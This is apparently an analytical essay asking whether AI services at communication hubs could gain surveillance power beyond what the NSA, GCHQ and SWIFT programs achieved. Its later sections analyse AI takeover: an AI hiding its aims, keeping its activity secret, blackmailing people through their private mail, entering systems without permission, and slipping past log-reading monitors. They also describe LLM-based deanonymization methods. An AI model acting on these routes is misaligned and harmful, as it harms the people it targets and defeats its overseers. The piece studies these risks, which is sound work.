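Legal limits on Stellar Wind made its most valuable tips the hardest to use. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who became the surveillance court's presiding judge in May 2002, did not want the government to use information from the program to obtain surveillance orders. The government could generally keep a phone number in an application only if the FBI had learned of it independently or would inevitably have discovered it. Tips that told the FBI something it couldn't have learned any other way had the highest counterfactual value,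 but they generally failed this test.

The restrictions probably had little effect in practice. An FBI lawyer told the inspector general that when a number in an application also appeared in a Stellar Wind report, the bureau nearly always had it on file already. Some agents found the restrictions frustrating, but none could name a case harmed by them. This suggests that the restrictions did little harm because the program gave the FBI little new information. It's also possible that agents never pursued cases they knew they couldn't take to court.

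Secrecy also lowered the yield and made it harder to measure. Field agents didn't know where the tips came from and couldn't judge how reliable they were. The analysts who surveyed the tips in 2006 chose not to contact field offices about them because questions might have exposed the program.

Targets also changed their habits. In 2011 a deputy director of the NSA's signals intelligence branch listed encryption and switching phone numbers among the agency's difficulties. Encryption hides the content of a message but usually leaves the metadata, so an analyst can still see whom a suspect contacts. If the suspect switches phones, a search for the old number misses the new calls. Analysts may recognise the pattern if the suspect calls the same friends, but a careful suspect will replace the friends' phones too.

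### The case for keeping it anyway

Defenders of bulk collection can accept most of this and still argue that the unread data is worth having. An agency that has just identified a suspect wants to know whom he was talking to last month, and it can't go back and record those calls. On this view, leaving 97 percent unread is no more a failure than leaving security-camera footage unwatched until there is a burglary.

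The main official study of this argument is the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015). In 2014 President Barack Obama asked intelligence officials whether software could let them collect only targeted information instead of bulk data, and they commissioned a committee of experts to help answer. The council concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection. One main reason, according to Space Daily's *Report says no technological replacement exists for bulk data collection* (2015), is that bulk data includes a record of past signals that may matter to later investigations. Better software could, however, help the agencies target collection more precisely, restrict searches of the data and audit how people use it.

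The committee's conclusion is convincing about what is technically possible. Software can improve the choice of what to collect today, but it can't recover a call from January if nobody kept the record. But the conclusion doesn't show how often such old records matter. The privacy board's majority found no case in which storing five years of American phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The argument for keeping old records is stronger for GCHQ's foreign interception, because foreign companies can be slow to hand over records. However, GCHQ stored the cable traffic itself for only days or weeks, so it could look back only a short way unless it had kept the metadata for longer.

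### What more analysts could have fixed

The PRESTON messages went unread and the FBI's recordings untranslated mainly because there were too few people to process them. The agencies already held this material and had grounds to think it mattered. The March 2010 report on MI5 described a shortage that left investigators with raw, unfiltered data in all but the highest-priority investigations, which suggests that more staff and better tools would have helped. Additional analysts might also have noticed the phone calls to Yemen, though they would still have had to judge what the calls meant.

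More analysis would not have decrypted a message, recovered a call that nobody recorded, made a tip usable in court after a judge had excluded it, or revealed a plan that the attacker never wrote down or discussed. The number of targets also limits yield but not volume. If there are 1,000 terrorists, a perfect program can find at most 1,000, whether it collects a billion messages or a trillion.

More analysis could have prevented only some of the false alarms. FBI agents dismissed some Stellar Wind tips after checking databases, and analysts with more time could have run those checks before the tips reached a field office. But the records couldn't show who had picked up the phone in the shop, so an agent in Seattle had to go to someone's door to find out.

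## Do AI systems already sit at comparable hubs?

The largest AI services hold the private writing of more than a billion people, and the companies that run them can read nearly all of it. In that respect they are already like the biggest email providers. They are less like SWIFT, because nobody has to use any particular one. Banks joined SWIFT to reach the banks that had already joined, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when other people sign up and can take the same question to a competitor.

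### What passes through them

OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, and over 100 million people were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November. Google's Gemini app has reached one billion users, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Rijo (2026) specifies in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that these are monthly users. That total includes people who open the app only once a month, so Gemini is probably well behind ChatGPT. Many people must also use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

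Google also sells other companies access to its models. In the autumn of 2026, those companies sent the models nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute. Some of that text must come from people who don't know that Google's models are processing it.

The available count of ChatGPT messages is older, from mid-2025, when about 700 million people used the service each week and sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is nearly 50 times as many messages as SWIFT carried, though this comparison counts a request for a recipe the same as an order to transfer millions of dollars.

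*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that practical guidance made up 28.3 percent of use, writing 28.1 percent and requests for information 21.3 percent. These categories don't show how revealing the material can be. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter tells OpenAI about the resignation before the employer knows, and OpenAI also receives the sentences that the writer later deletes.

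Users also increasingly connect other services to AI systems. OpenAI says ChatGPT can link to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, Teams, Slack and SharePoint, and the company's Codex tool works on programmers' code. On 27 October 2026, MacRumors reported that ChatGPT could now search, read and send iCloud mail and edit iCloud calendars.

OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, are always on. A dot monitors a connected mailbox or calendar and, unprompted, flags changes the user may have missed. With permission, it can sign in to websites using stored passwords and pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a service OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The user must confirm every payment, and Wallet is so far available only to some US subscribers.

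A connected mailbox also exposes people who never signed up. If Ana connects her account, her dot can read what Ben writes to her. If users connected a tenth of all mailboxes and people wrote to each other at random, AI companies would have access to 19 percent of exchanges through at least one of the two mailboxes (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).

Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026), a company blog post, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI also began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved facts with a memory that ChatGPT compiles automatically from past conversations. Someone who wanted to learn about a user from old chats would have to search through them, but the memory already summarizes the person. The memory may also make users reluctant to leave, which would give AI services some of the staying power that SWIFT gets from its network.

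### How they compare with older hubs

The table compares ChatGPT with the hubs from earlier sections. The ChatGPT retention rule comes from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

| Hub | Share of traffic | Can the operator read the content? | How long does the data last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 53.3 million payment messages a day in 2024; "monopolistic" in its market, according to the European Commission in 1997 | Yes | Up to five years in the US Treasury's copy, longer if an analyst opened the message |
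| Google's mail service | Receives mail for 21.8% of the internet's top domains that publish mail records | Usually | Generally until the user deletes it |
| One transatlantic cable | About 0.05% of the world's bearers (47 of 100,000) | Only what the senders left unencrypted | The carrier normally keeps no copy; GCHQ could store some traffic for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, well under 1% of all internet communications | Yes | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |

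ChatGPT's share of internet traffic is small because the total includes every web page and automated signal. Its share of all the questions people ask AI systems would be a better measure, but no reliable count of those questions exists.

The biggest difference is who can read the content. Some email is encrypted so that even the provider can't read it, but that doesn't work with a chatbot, because the model has to read a question to answer it. A company could run the model in sealed hardware that its own staff can't open, but ordinary ChatGPT evidently doesn't work that way, since OpenAI can hand over chats when it receives a warrant.

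Some business customers have more protection. OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, and administrators of its Enterprise accounts decide how long to keep conversations.

The company that runs the service, a state that compels the company, and the model itself could each use all this. They have different interests, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the others.

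### What the companies observe

Companies study their traffic in aggregate to find out what people use it for. For its study with the Harvard economist, OpenAI drew on what OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls a "privacy-preserving analysis" of 1.5 million conversations. (*What ChatGPT Users Want* counts 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.)

Anthropic described its own method, Clio, in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users, so an employee might see that many people want help with job applications but not who they are. Anthropic tried it on a million conversations.

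Clio can also find things that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic used it to spot a network of accounts producing spam to raise websites' search rankings. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but together they showed that the accounts were coordinated. GCHQ's searches for people it hasn't yet identified have a similar aim.

Companies also look for individual rule-breakers. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to an earlier edition of the same page. The total doesn't show how many dangerous users Anthropic found, because it includes people who used the service from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and many bans may have nothing to do with dangerous behaviour.

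The appeals give some idea of how often the bans are wrong. Users appealed 398,000 times, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans, roughly one in ten of those appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The true number is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, though some innocent users won't have appealed either.

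The child-safety figures are closer to a measure of yield. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84 percent of Anthropic's came from matching uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known images, which works like searching with a selector. Another 13 percent came from software that recognises uncatalogued images. Those reports probably add more, because they can point to victims the police don't know about. Neither company's total shows how many reports led to an arrest or a rescue.

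A single account can also reveal a lot. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also had it edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI inferred from these reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could see the reports because the user pasted them into a chat window, whereas a foreign intelligence service would normally have to hack a police computer or recruit an officer to get them.

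This is one of the better examples of useful intelligence from any hub, though OpenAI chose which case to publish and outsiders can't check its reading of the chats. Other finds have mattered less. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning a group of accounts, probably from China, that had produced social media posts and cartoons against American data centres and tariffs. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, the campaign achieved "basically nothing".

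### What a state can compel

The broadest known order to an AI company came from a copyright case, not a security agency. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and they wanted chat logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) explains that she thought it was too early to decide whether preserving the logs was proportionate.

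The order covered free users, most paying individuals and small teams, and businesses that used OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its promises to users, but complied while it appealed.

The two sides then negotiated an end to the duty. In October the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which released OpenAI from preserving new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 listed websites, most of which look like news sites.

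OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can see it. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the second half of that month were still within the 30-day limit when the order was issued on 13 May.

The publishers have since won access to other logs. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over conversations from the results. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

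The publishers later asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August, Moreno (2026) reported that OpenAI denied violating the order (*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The main case was still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

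A court can override a company's deletion policy, and in OpenAI's case one lawsuit between private parties was enough. The users whose chats OpenAI kept were not suspected of anything. SWIFT's users were in a similar position after 2001, but they didn't learn about the subpoenas for almost five years, while OpenAI's users found out within weeks.

Ordinary government requests are far narrower, but their number is growing quickly. "Non-content" requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payment information, and "content" requests are for what the user wrote and received.

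| OpenAI, requests received | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months, much faster than the number of users. As with European requests under the TFTP, this growth is some evidence that police find the answers useful. The numbers are still very small for a service of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, and Anthropic received two content requests covering eight accounts. Both companies' policies require valid legal process except in emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety.

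AI companies give the authorities far more information on their own initiative than in response to government requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent about 160 child-safety reports for every government request it received.

Section 702's definition of a provider, which Congress widened in 2024, almost certainly covers these services too. The US government could therefore target a foreigner abroad who uses Claude or ChatGPT, just as it can target one who uses Gmail.

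The companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only as a range. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands, affecting 0 to 249 accounts, for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses a narrower range, 0 to 99, but reports a year late, so its latest figure covers 2024. Both ranges include zero, so the public can't tell whether either company has ever received such a demand.

But even if OpenAI had reached the upper limit of 249 accounts in each half of 2025, those accounts would equal only 0.14 percent of that year's Section 702 targets. So AI chats were at most a marginal source for PRISM in 2025. Intelligence agencies could still get chats by hacking a company or a user, and no transparency report would count that.

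### AI inside the older hubs

AI is also moving into existing hubs. Google and Microsoft, the two largest mail providers, both run large AI services. Google has built Gemini into Gmail, where it can summarise a long exchange. This gives Google little new access, since it already held the messages. But software can now extract the meaning of a message, whereas older filters mostly looked for spam, viruses and particular words.

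SWIFT added AI to its fraud-screening service in January 2025. The software compares a new payment with patterns in past transactions and warns the bank if the payment looks unusual. SWIFT removes direct identifiers from the past transactions. Card networks have screened purchases with machine learning for years, and phone companies use similar methods against fraudulent calls. Unlike the Treasury's analysts, SWIFT's software is allowed to search the messages for suspicious patterns, but it is used to detect fraud, and the results go to the bank involved.

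Signals agencies disclose less. In a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI, GCHQ described plans to use the technology to map trafficking networks, find grooming in chat rooms and detect malicious software. Because these were only plans, they add no evidence on yield.

In most of these systems, AI sorts material for an institution that already had the right to see it. The hub's operator still decides what to do with a warning, such as whether to hold a payment.

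### When the model acts

Sometimes, however, the model acts on what it reads before any employee or official is involved. ChatGPT can already monitor connected apps and act when something changes. OpenAI's examples include updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Here the model follows the user's standing instructions. Dots go a little further by choosing which changes to raise.

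In the Chinese case, ChatGPT refused a request to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister. That refusal alone would not have exposed the wider operation, which became public because OpenAI investigated, connected the request with the status reports, and published the result.

A model that serves a billion people doesn't process all their writing together. Each conversation runs separately, so the instance reading Ana's mail has no access to what another instance has read in Ben's. ChatGPT's memory is also specific to each user's account. Training can carry some information between users, slowly and imperfectly, since OpenAI may use consumer chats to improve its models unless the user opts out.

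An AI company's logs bring its users' conversations together, and a model normally processes them in bulk only when staff assign it to, as Anthropic does with Clio. A model with standing access to those logs would be much closer to the watcher in Bentham's panopticon than any single chatbot is today.

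## Would an AI at a hub gain more than the agencies did?

An AI at a hub would probably learn more than the agencies did, because software can now read in full the material that their analysts mostly left unread. Whether the AI would also gain more power is much less clear. It would still miss information that never reaches the hub, and officials could still ignore the warnings they receive.

### The price of reading everything

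Around 2011, the NSA collected roughly 250 million messages a year under Section 702, according to the surveillance court. If each message is 500 tokens long, a little under 400 words, a year's collection comes to 125 billion tokens. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged ten cents per million tokens read by Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. At that price, Luna could read the whole collection for $12,500.

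A model that reads messages also has to write a note on each one, and the table allows 50 tokens per note, or about two sentences.

| OpenAI model | Reading 250 million messages | Writing the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $12,500 | $6,250 | $18,750 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $250,000 | $125,000 | $375,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,250,000 | $625,000 | $1,875,000 |

These are list prices, and OpenAI was offering large business customers the same prices at the end of October. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more because it would write many more tokens.

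An analyst who spent one minute on each message would need about 2,300 working years. At an assumed $100,000 a year, that would cost $230 million, roughly 12,000 times Luna's price. Analysts can close an obviously irrelevant message in seconds, but even at five seconds per message, they would need about 190 working years and cost 1,000 times as much as Luna.

The price of reading text with AI is also falling quickly. At the end of July OpenAI cut the price of the previous Luna model by roughly 80 percent, to 20 cents per million tokens read, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The price of reading with the company's cheapest model fell from about a dollar per million tokens to ten cents in two months.

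Some of the old backlogs would now be cheap to clear. At OpenAI's list price, the FBI could transcribe its 500,000 hours of untranslated recordings for about $135,000, although the software might do badly on noisy calls in rare dialects. Luna could process the items that went unviewed under Britain's PRESTON program for about $240, if each were a 500-token text.

Nobody could afford to read an entire cable this way. The bearers that GCHQ had reportedly tapped could carry 20 petabytes a day. At four bytes per token, reading that much with Luna would cost about $500 million a day. Most of the traffic is video or encrypted text that isn't worth reading, so an AI at a cable would still depend on filtering like GCHQ's.

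False alarms would also remain, because targets are rare. If a model wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, it would produce 250,000 false flags. Astra could reread them all for about $1,250, not counting its replies. If it dismissed nine in ten, investigators would still have 25,000 to look into, which would take about 110 working years at one working day each. Rereading would remove fewer false flags if Astra made the same mistakes as the first model.

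Cheap AI reading can also help the people who supervise surveillance. In 2011 the NSA needed more than a month to check its sample of upstream transactions by hand. Luna could read all 13.25 million transactions for about $6,600, even if each were ten times as long as an ordinary message. It could not have resolved the 224 doubtful bundles, because they didn't contain the information needed to resolve them.

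### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A model that reads everything may also connect things that no analyst thought to compare. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind an anonymous account.

The experiment started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web for the person. It named 226 people correctly, or 67 percent, and 25 incorrectly. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, investigating all 349,823 of the Section 702 targets in 2025 would cost between $350,000 and $1.4 million.

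In a larger test, the researchers searched about 89,000 accounts for those of 987 known people. A model condensed each account's posts into a short biography, and software found the 100 biographies most similar to each person's LinkedIn profile. A second model picked the most likely match, or none, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence score. When the researchers accepted only the most confident answers, so that 99 percent were right, the method found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older method that other researchers had developed to identify people from their film ratings found 0.1 percent.

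The valve broker who switches to a new address under a false name poses a similar problem. A GCHQ analyst had to guess which three or four criteria would pick him out. A model with access to both accounts could compare everything he wrote in each, without knowing in advance whether a grade of steel or frequent complaints about ferries would identify him.

But the people in these tests were easier to find than someone like the broker. They had published their identities, so they probably hadn't been careful about what else they revealed. The researchers accept that this may inflate the share of people their method finds. They think the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases, which is plausible for a cautious system but untested on people who are hiding. The method also worked much better on people who revealed more. In a test on film fans, it found 3.1 percent of those who had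 mentioned one film in both halves of their posts and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. An email provider holds far more about most people than a film forum does, so an AI there might do better than these results suggest.

In their boldest claim, Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, one version of their method would still find about 9 percent of the real matches, with 90 percent of its guesses correct. That would greatly reduce the false-alarm problem, but the test was too small to establish it. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine, so it could make only one false match and still be right 90 percent of the time. The researchers had about 5,000 accounts without a match. The method must have made no false matches among them at that setting, but a method that made one per 5,000 accounts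 on average would also make none in more than a third of such tests. Used on a million accounts, that method would produce about 200 false matches alongside the nine real ones.

Lermen and colleagues mention a less impressive result, from a study by Nyffenegger and others in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

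American national security agencies already use AI to analyse intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that they used Claude extensively for this and for planning operations. He was explaining why he had refused a demand from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

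The department wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Amodei supported foreign intelligence work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine such records into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale.

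If Amodei is right, a government can buy some of what a hub offers from many small sellers, and access to the hub matters less. He gave no example or test. The best support for his claim comes from Lermen and colleagues, whose agent needed only forum posts and ordinary web searches.

Within two days of the statement, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the government bar its contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

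Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The government had argued that Anthropic could retain secret access to its models after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology days before he called the company a threat.

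Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The judges thought the law used for the designation did not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. But the judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

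Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

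The appeals court's reasoning applies to any AI at a hub, though no one has shown that Anthropic interfered with a model it had delivered. The company that trains a model can influence what the model detects and which requests it refuses, even if the company never sees the data. The nearest precedent is Crypto AG, whose secret owners gained access through the design of its machines rather than by holding customers' messages.

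The dispute also shows that a single company's refusal may achieve little, because the government can ask another supplier. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains that Congress has left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies".

### The argument for a decisive advantage

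A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the takeover he describes, an AI hides its aims while it prepares and acts openly only once it is strong enough. It wins because it is far better than people at skills such as strategy, hacking and research, and it doesn't have to start at a hub.

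The hub version of the argument adds Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect and Amodei's point that analysis takes few resources with AI. It has four premises: the AI can see a large share of what its rivals do, it has the resources to analyse all of it, the rivals don't find out, and it can act on what it learns.

The three surveillance programs offer only weak support for the first premise. The Treasury took 17 percent of SWIFT's message types and nothing from ordinary euro transfers. PRISM covered the accounts of chosen targets, and GCHQ had probably tapped about 0.2 percent of the world's bearers. An AI company has one advantage over the agencies, since it holds everything its users type. But prevailing over all rivals requires knowing what the most careful ones are planning, and they have the best reasons to keep their plans off a foreign company's computers. The Chinese user who pasted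 police reports into ChatGPT shows that some officials are careless, but it would be risky to count on generals making the same mistake.

The biggest change since 2013 is that analysis takes much less labor. An AI at a hub could read all of a backlog like PRESTON's and might well find plots that the agencies missed. It would have helped much less with the Stellar Wind tips, because the records didn't contain the information needed to resolve them.

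The law was the main limit on the Treasury's analysis. In the earlier example, an AI free of the search rules could have identified all eleven people who had sent money to the woman in Gaziantep, and then everyone those eleven had paid. Any extra intelligence would have come from ignoring the rules, which a government could also have done without an AI, though it would have needed many more analysts.

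Cheap analysis also isn't an advantage if everyone has it. OpenAI sells Luna to almost anyone, and Axios reports that Chinese companies offer even cheaper models that buyers can run on their own computers. A rival government can use one of these models to go through its own intercepts or check its staff's messages for leaks. The AI at the hub would be ahead only to the extent that it had data its rivals lacked or was much better than the models they could get.

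The record gives the secrecy premise more support. The SWIFT program stayed secret for nearly five years, and the CIA owned Crypto AG for almost half a century, though parts of the story came out along the way. Tempora stayed secret for about 18 months. The secrecy usually ended because a person talked, as Snowden did. Unlike the agencies, an AI acting without human accomplices would have nobody to betray it. But its work would leave records on the operator's computers, and unusual activity might show up in the electricity or computing bill. Secrecy would also be hard to keep once the AI started using what it knew, because trying to prevail over every rival at once would be far more conspicuous than Reagan's airstrike on Libya.

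The United States is the best test of the last premise, because it had access to several hubs as well as sanctions, police and the world's strongest armed forces. It still did not prevail over all its rivals, so hub access and great power together were not enough for a decisive advantage. For example, its intercepts did not free the hostages in Iran quickly or win Brazil's vote at the UN.

Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that the United States couldn't read most of what it collected, mostly had to follow its own laws, and wasn't trying to dominate everyone. The record is therefore strong evidence about access alone, but weaker evidence about access combined with the ability to read large volumes with little effort, which no government had during these programs.

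### What the agencies had that an AI lacks

The agencies could compel companies, pay for new equipment and ask the police to make an arrest. An AI has only the powers that its operator gives it or that it can take. The operator can also log what the AI does, restrict which data it sees, and switch it off.

The Anthropic dispute offers mixed evidence about switching an AI off. Within days of a disagreement, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, with no proof that the model had done anything wrong. Carrying out the order took longer. Lin blocked parts of it early in the case and noted that officials were still discussing whether to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work. After the appeals court's ruling, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned contractors that depended on Claude to expect disruption. The more an institution relies on an AI, the harder it will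 be to cut off, just as European businesses found it hard to give up American data services.

Restrictions have a similar weakness. An operator can forbid an AI to identify anonymous people, but Lermen and colleagues point out that their method splits the job into summarising, searching and ranking, which each look harmless. They doubt that AI companies can detect such misuse. In their test on interviews with scientists, the agent refused or declined to answer in 22 of 33 cases, but it still identified nine people, as far as the researchers could check by hand.

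Logging looks more promising, because overseers can also use AI to read cheaply. SWIFT's overseers could read all of the Treasury's searches only because analysts ran about 40 per working day. An AI might run 40 a second, which no human team could follow, but a model such as Luna could read a million tokens of its logs for ten cents. People would still have to investigate anything it flagged. The reviewing model might also miss the same things as the model it was watching, particularly if the same company had trained both, so an operator would do better to use a model from another company.

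### When the same system watches and acts

The strongest reason to think an AI would gain more is that the agencies' greatest weakness was getting someone to act on what they had learned. An AI that can send messages, move money or run software needs nobody else's approval if its operator lets it act alone. A system that could both read messages and freeze accounts would do whatever its instructions or training led it to do, whether or not that was right.

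An AI might also gain powers its operator never gave it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents weaken the claim that an AI can see and do only what its operator allows.

It is easier to foresee what such a system could do to individuals than what it could do to governments. Lermen and colleagues describe work by Heiding and others in which AI agents gathered public information about people and wrote deceptive emails to them. The agents built comprehensive profiles of 88 percent of the targets, and people clicked on the links in their emails about as often as on links in emails written by human experts. An AI that could read someone's private mail would know much more than these agents did, and could use that knowledge to impersonate a colleague or threaten to reveal an affair.

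This would be leverage in the strict sense, because it could change what the person does. There is no public example of the Treasury, the NSA or GCHQ using data from the three programs this way, but they had laws and reputations to consider.

Blackmailing individuals falls far short of a decisive advantage. An AI that blackmailed a bank clerk could perhaps get a payment through. To defeat a government, it would need many such people to obey at once without any of them going to the police, or it would need control of the systems a country runs on, such as its power grid. Each extra victim would make discovery more likely. We can't tell from the agencies' record whether a much more capable AI could manage this, because none of the programs tried to coerce people on that scale.

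The operators can keep the separation between watching and acting that limited the agencies. They could require an AI at a hub to wait for approval before it acts on anything it has read in other people's messages, much as the Treasury waits for SWIFT's overseers and ChatGPT Wallet waits for the user. The delay would be harmful in emergencies like the Afghan kidnapping. In ordinary business it would mostly be inconvenient, so a company with impatient customers will be tempted to remove the requirement.
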